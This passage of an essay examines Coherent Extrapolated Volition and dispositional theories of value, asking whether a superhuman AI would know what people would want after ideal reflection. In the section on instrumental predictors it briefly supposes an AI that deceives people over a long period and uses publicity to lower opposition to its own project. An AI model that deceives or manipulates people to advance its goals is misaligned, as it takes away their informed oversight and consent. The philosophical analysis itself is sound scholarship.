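Hearing both sides may reduce this dependence. When participants had already seen a similar disaster described the opposite way, their choices were closer to an even split, so the wording affected them less. In Tessler and colleagues' assembly, separate groups also tended to move in the same direction on five of the nine questions, although they had read different statements. The evidence was weak for three of those five, and all the groups used the same machine, but the result suggests that people can reach some conclusions by several routes.

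When the conclusion depends on the route the deliberation takes, no amount of information about the panel's members is enough to determine what they would conclude. Someone first has to specify the procedure, and the same is true of any ideal form of reflection. If the inquiry is real, an instrumental predictor can find part of the procedure in its timetable.

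## Coherent extrapolated volition: predicting what people would want under ideal reflection

Anyone who wants to predict the outcome of ideal reflection must first describe the procedure. The best-known description for an AI is in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes that a superintelligent machine should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Such a machine would need to know people's idealized values because it would be instructed to act on them. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that first predicts what an idealized version of us would want, does this for humanity as a whole, and finds the desires that converge.

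Yudkowsky later restated the idea in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, where he recommends it for a project's second AI at the earliest, because it is too complicated for a first attempt. Whether to build such a machine is a separate question from what it would need to know, and from whether an AI that predicts people only as a means to other goals would learn the same things.

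### What each clause requires

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred chooses box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's *volition*, as opposed to his decision, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

This illustrates the first clause, *knew more*. The predictor has to know a fact that Fred doesn't, and also that Fred chose the box only to get the diamond. A swindler who sells Fred the empty box needs to know the same two things.

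Predicting what someone would want if they *thought faster* takes more work. Suppose someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would find and prefer a method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. The predictor has to solve the problem and foresee that the person would like the solution. Yudkowsky also uses this clause to cover thinking more intelligently. No one has ever watched a person become much more intelligent, so the predictor has no examples to learn from.

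In the example for *were more the people we wished we were*, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The machine examines the history of Fred's mind, recognizes the excuse, and calculates that he would be horrified by his plan if his hatred faded. A system that only needed to predict whether Steve would be alive next week would have to know about Fred's hatred, but not what Fred would think after years of personal growth.

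The phrase *had grown up farther together* means that the machine has to predict how people would influence each other, especially in ways that make them kinder. It can't extrapolate each person in isolation. Eight billion people form about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody could predict all their interactions exactly, and thinks the same is probably true of a single person, so the machine would have to estimate probabilities.

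The remaining clauses are about what to do with the results. Where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the machine should leave the options open, so it has to identify those decisions. Where people disagree, it has to compare how strongly and how clearly each of them would want something. Yudkowsky says a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. If the strengths were 1 and 8 on some common scale, the totals would be 60 and 80. Predicting only how each person would vote wouldn't be enough to make this comparison.

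Finally, the machine should extrapolate and interpret people's wishes the way they would want it to. Before it can predict what Fred would want, it has to determine which of his desires he would want it to count. It may also rewrite or replace the procedure, so it has to predict what people would think of the procedure.

Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. He would readily agree with a short-distance result, accept a medium-distance one after long education and argument, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

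The machine should give more weight to warnings from our distant future selves than to their requests. If there is an 80 percent chance that those selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. When predictions of what we would want are too uncertain and contradictory, an early version of the machine should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

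### Value as a fact about minds

Philosophers had already tried to define value in terms of what people would want under better conditions. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To complete this definition, he has to say what valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the connection holds necessarily. Yudkowsky's clauses in effect specify the ideal conditions, and Arbital's account includes every living human in "we".

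Lewis first presented the theory in a symposium, Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*. In his part, Michael Smith wanted to explain how a moral judgment can be a belief and still motivate the person who holds it. If believing that an act is right means believing that one would favour it under suitable conditions, the link to motivation is less mysterious. But defining value as the result of ideal reflection does not guarantee that there is such a result, and Smith noted that someone could accept his analysis and still deny that any moral judgment is true.

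Peter Railton, and Smith in his later work, developed theories in which the idealized self acts as an adviser. On their view, your good, or what you have reason to do, depends on what a better-informed and more rational version of you would want you to do in your actual situation. An adviser who could recognize every poisonous mushroom might gather wild ones herself, but she would advise you to buy yours. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) lists Railton among many philosophers who define a person's good by her informed preferences. These theories apply to one person at a time, while Yudkowsky's machine also has to combine the results for everyone.

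Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* discusses a more idealized proposal from Roderick Firth, that moral truth depends on the reactions of an observer who knows every non-moral fact. Firth admitted that any plausible description of this observer would partly describe God. Ben-Moshe objects that we would then have no clear way to find out how the observer reacts. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, a well-informed and unbiased person whom people learn to imagine by seeing themselves through others' eyes.

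### Why a superhuman predictor might know the answer

Lewis says his theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. If he is right, what the smoker would want after ideal reflection is a fact about how his mind would respond to certain conditions, just as it is a fact that he would duck if someone threw a brick at him. A good enough model of the smoker's mind should contain both facts.

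Planning already requires answers to hypothetical questions. To choose the best price for cigarettes, a system has to predict what a smoker would do at many prices, even though he will see only one. It could use the same model of him to predict what he would want if he knew all the relevant facts and had ten years to think. Yudkowsky supposes that his machine might even have a complete readout of a person's brain. With that and enough computing power, it could find the answer by running the model.

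This is the strongest argument that a superhuman AI would know what we want. It refutes the idea that human values are too mysterious for a machine to understand. But it shows only that an AI could work out what people would want under ideal reflection if its model of them stayed accurate under conditions that never occur, it had a reason to run the calculation, and the question had a definite answer.

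### The path nobody follows

Suppose two models of the smoker make identical forecasts about everything he will ever do and the effects of anything the AI might do to him, but differ about what he would conclude after a decade of ideal reflection. Both models would get the same score in training and be equally useful for planning, so neither training nor planning would correct the one that was wrong.

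A compact model of his real motives would probably still be accurate in situations slightly different from those he has actually faced. For example, it could predict his anger if he learned that his cigarettes contained sawdust. Longer extrapolations are less reliable. If reflection is a chain of steps, and the model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it has a 90 percent chance of getting ten steps right. The chance is 37 percent for a hundred steps and about 0.004 percent for a thousand. Errors may matter less in real reflection, since people can reach the same conclusion by different routes, but the opinion changes measured in deliberation experiments give only limited support for relying on this.

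An AI that is trying to steer people therefore benefits mostly from what Yudkowsky would call short-distance extrapolation. For example, if it is deceiving people over a long period, it helps to predict what they would object to if they found out more.

The AI may also change what people value. Arbital rejects the suggestion that a machine should simply predict what civilization will think in a thousand years, partly because the machine's own actions would affect the answer. Even if the machine did nothing, people might accidentally turn themselves into blissful idiots while trying to modify their brains. Someone trying to identify people's idealized values has to exclude such influences, but an AI that predicts people only as a means to other goals has to include them because they affect what happens.

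Suppose 30 percent of people would oppose an AI's project after ideal reflection, but the AI's publicity will reduce actual opposition to 5 percent. The AI needs to predict the 5 percent figure to plan well. The better it is at changing minds, the less it needs to know what people would have concluded without its interference.

An instrumental predictor could still have a reason to work out people's idealized values. If people had built another powerful machine that followed Yudkowsky's proposal, the predictor would have to anticipate that machine's conclusions about those values to predict its behavior. A system might also calculate people's idealized values out of something like curiosity, or because doing so required very little computation. But these reasons depend on the system's goals and circumstances, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee them.

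### Why idealize at all?

The philosopher David Enoch has questioned whether theories that base value on people's desires can justify idealizing those desires. Sobel illustrates Enoch's argument with a watch. We keep a watch's battery charged so that it will show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would lose this reason to charge the battery. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, there seems to be no independent truth that better-informed desires could track more reliably.

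Enoch suspects that philosophers appeal to idealized desires because actual desires give implausible answers. For example, a woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would be miserable together. But if philosophers adjust the idealization until it gives the answer they already believe, the idealization isn't what makes that answer true.

Sobel replies that the purpose of information is simpler: it ensures that a desire responds to what the option is like. People who test ice cream cleanse their palates and vary the order of the flavours so that their preferences reflect the ice cream and not the toothpaste they used that morning. They don't need to know in advance which flavour should win. Sobel adds that someone trying to rig the results would be unlikely to pick a procedure whose results are so hard to know.

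Sobel's reply is convincing for the clause about knowing more. Carlsmith, who has found this kind of theory attractive himself, argues that information settles much less than people expect. More information can show Fred where the diamond is, but not how to weigh loyalty against compassion or a strong intuition against a simple principle, so someone still has to decide how the reflection should proceed.

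Carlsmith doubts that the facts alone can identify the right procedure for reflection, because they don't determine, for example, whether people should reflect in a calm mood or a passionate one. One could use the procedure a person favours now, but he may be torn between several, or favour one that protects his prejudices. Using the procedure he would favour after ideal reflection makes the definition circular, like telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to choose one by voting under the best rule.

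An extrapolation procedure can also win people's approval by changing their values. Someone whom a machine has brainwashed into loving paperclips may look back on the brainwashing as the moment he learned the truth. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating people as they would wish to be extrapolated, but working out that wish requires an initial procedure, and according to Arbital, even "know more" seems value-laden.

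The choice of idealization procedure can determine whether a person's idealized self is an altruist or an egoist. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist's idealized self may be an egoist if full information includes the experience of reading the novel, but may still be an altruist if the procedure protects her from it as it would from brainwashing. Even an exact prediction of the novel's effect on her would not determine which of these selves to count as her idealized self.

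A fully informed mind might also be nothing like the person whose values it is meant to represent. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who prefers intricate patterns of light among tiny mirrors to a world of happy puppies and can't explain why. He sees no obvious way to tell whether this being has discovered something precious or gone wrong. In the 1990s, Connie Rosati raised a related doubt about whether a person could take in everything she might experience and remain enough like herself for the informed version to have authority over her.

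A reader's comment on Arbital describes another of Sobel's objections. The perfect adviser might find ordinary life so inferior that it recommended death. The reader suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time. The restriction is sensible, but it appeals to us partly because we already believe death would be the wrong advice, so we would be using our current values to choose the procedure meant to correct them.

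### Two verdicts on smoking

Suppose the smoker knows all the relevant facts about tobacco and his health. He can quit, smoke two cigarettes every Saturday, or keep smoking a packet a day. When he compares the options in pairs, his preferences go in a circle. Arbital points out that experiments have found such circles, which can arise because each comparison draws attention to a different quality.

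Here, he thinks about his lungs when he compares a packet a day with giving up. When he compares giving up with smoking only on Saturdays, he thinks about a small pleasure with little risk. But when he compares smoking only on Saturdays with a packet a day, he thinks about spending the whole week waiting for Saturday. The strengths in the table are invented.

| Comparison | What he prefers | Strength of preference |
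|---|---|---|
| Giving up or a packet a day | Giving up | 9 |
| Saturday smoking or giving up | Saturday smoking | 4 |
| A packet a day or Saturday smoking | A packet a day | 2 |

One reasonable procedure is to discard only his weakest preference, which is for a packet a day over Saturday smoking. That breaks the circle and leaves a ranking, with Saturday smoking first, giving up second and a packet a day last.

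Another reasonable procedure is to add up the strengths in favour of each option and subtract those against it. Giving up scores 9 − 4 = 5, Saturday smoking scores 4 − 2 = 2, and a packet a day scores 2 − 9 = −7, so on this procedure he should give up.

An AI could know all three preferences and their exact strengths, and calculate both results perfectly, without learning which result he really wants. It could ask him to choose between the procedures, but he might choose one because he liked its result, or change his mind when someone explained it differently. The AI could predict these responses too. As with the rival accounts in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, choosing between the procedures requires an assumption that the predictions don't contain.

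### Agreement on the large questions

Both procedures do imply that he shouldn't smoke a packet a day. Defenders of idealized values hope that something similar is true of people in general. Arbital suggests that almost everyone would still want not to be eaten by a machine that makes paperclips, however their values were extrapolated, although they might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should then protect people from being eaten and let them choose their own toppings.

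Yudkowsky's original proposal contains a similar example. He imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what code Fred would want an AI to have. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs. But the present Fred already wouldn't want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

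Philosophers have long worried that idealized people might disagree. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this a recurring problem for dispositional theories. Ben-Moshe cites Thomas Carson's suggestion that ideal observers might agree about only some moral questions. Adam Smith noted that manners considered very polite in Russia would have seemed rude at the French court. Ben-Moshe thinks an impartial spectator could allow this variety and still condemn slavery and genocide everywhere. Carlsmith likewise expects that hardly any plausible version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks.

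Yudkowsky also allowed that people's reflection might end in different places. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes the task as combining the possible *reflective equilibria* of the whole species, meaning the stable balances people might reach between their principles and their judgments of particular cases. His rules also require less agreement to prevent a narrow range of outcomes than to bring one about. If a few widely shared objections are enough to avoid catastrophe, it may not matter that reflection leaves much else undecided.

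This reply is persuasive for familiar catastrophes, but it doesn't show that an AI would know people's idealized values. People already object to being killed, so an AI that met Barnett's standard of matching an ordinary person's judgment would recognize that as a bad outcome. It could do so without knowing what people would think about cigarettes, art or population size after a thousand years of reflection.

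Agreement is also less certain on large questions that people have never had to face. Arbital considers the possibility that 90 percent of people, under any reasonable extrapolation, would accept a world where they could own artificial beings as slaves. Yudkowsky suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors veto the result. The machine would then try again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolated wishes rejected that result too, the machine would shut down. Given the same facts about humanity, the machine might permit slavery without this veto but forbid it with one.

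The method of combining people's wishes can make just as much difference. One option is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *parliamentary model*, in which representatives of different views bargain and can use more of their influence on the decisions they care about most. According to Arbital, if bargaining failed, Bostrom's original version held a lottery that gave each representative a chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this lottery gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer.

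Suppose 1 percent of people would put everyone else in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad for its victims as the best future is good. If an ordinary person values the best future at 1, an empty future at 0 and hell at −100, and expects any other dictator to create the best future, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to her. This is slightly worse than an empty future. She would therefore do better to let the 1 percent have all the world's resources, provided they promised not to create hell. If the fallback were an empty future instead, the 1 percent could not use the lottery to threaten her, and she could hold out for a much better agreement.

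Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added in 2023. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement the proposal. An AI that could predict everyone's wishes perfectly could calculate the outcome under either fallback. But it couldn't work out from its predictions which fallback was fair, even though the choice could determine who controlled the future.
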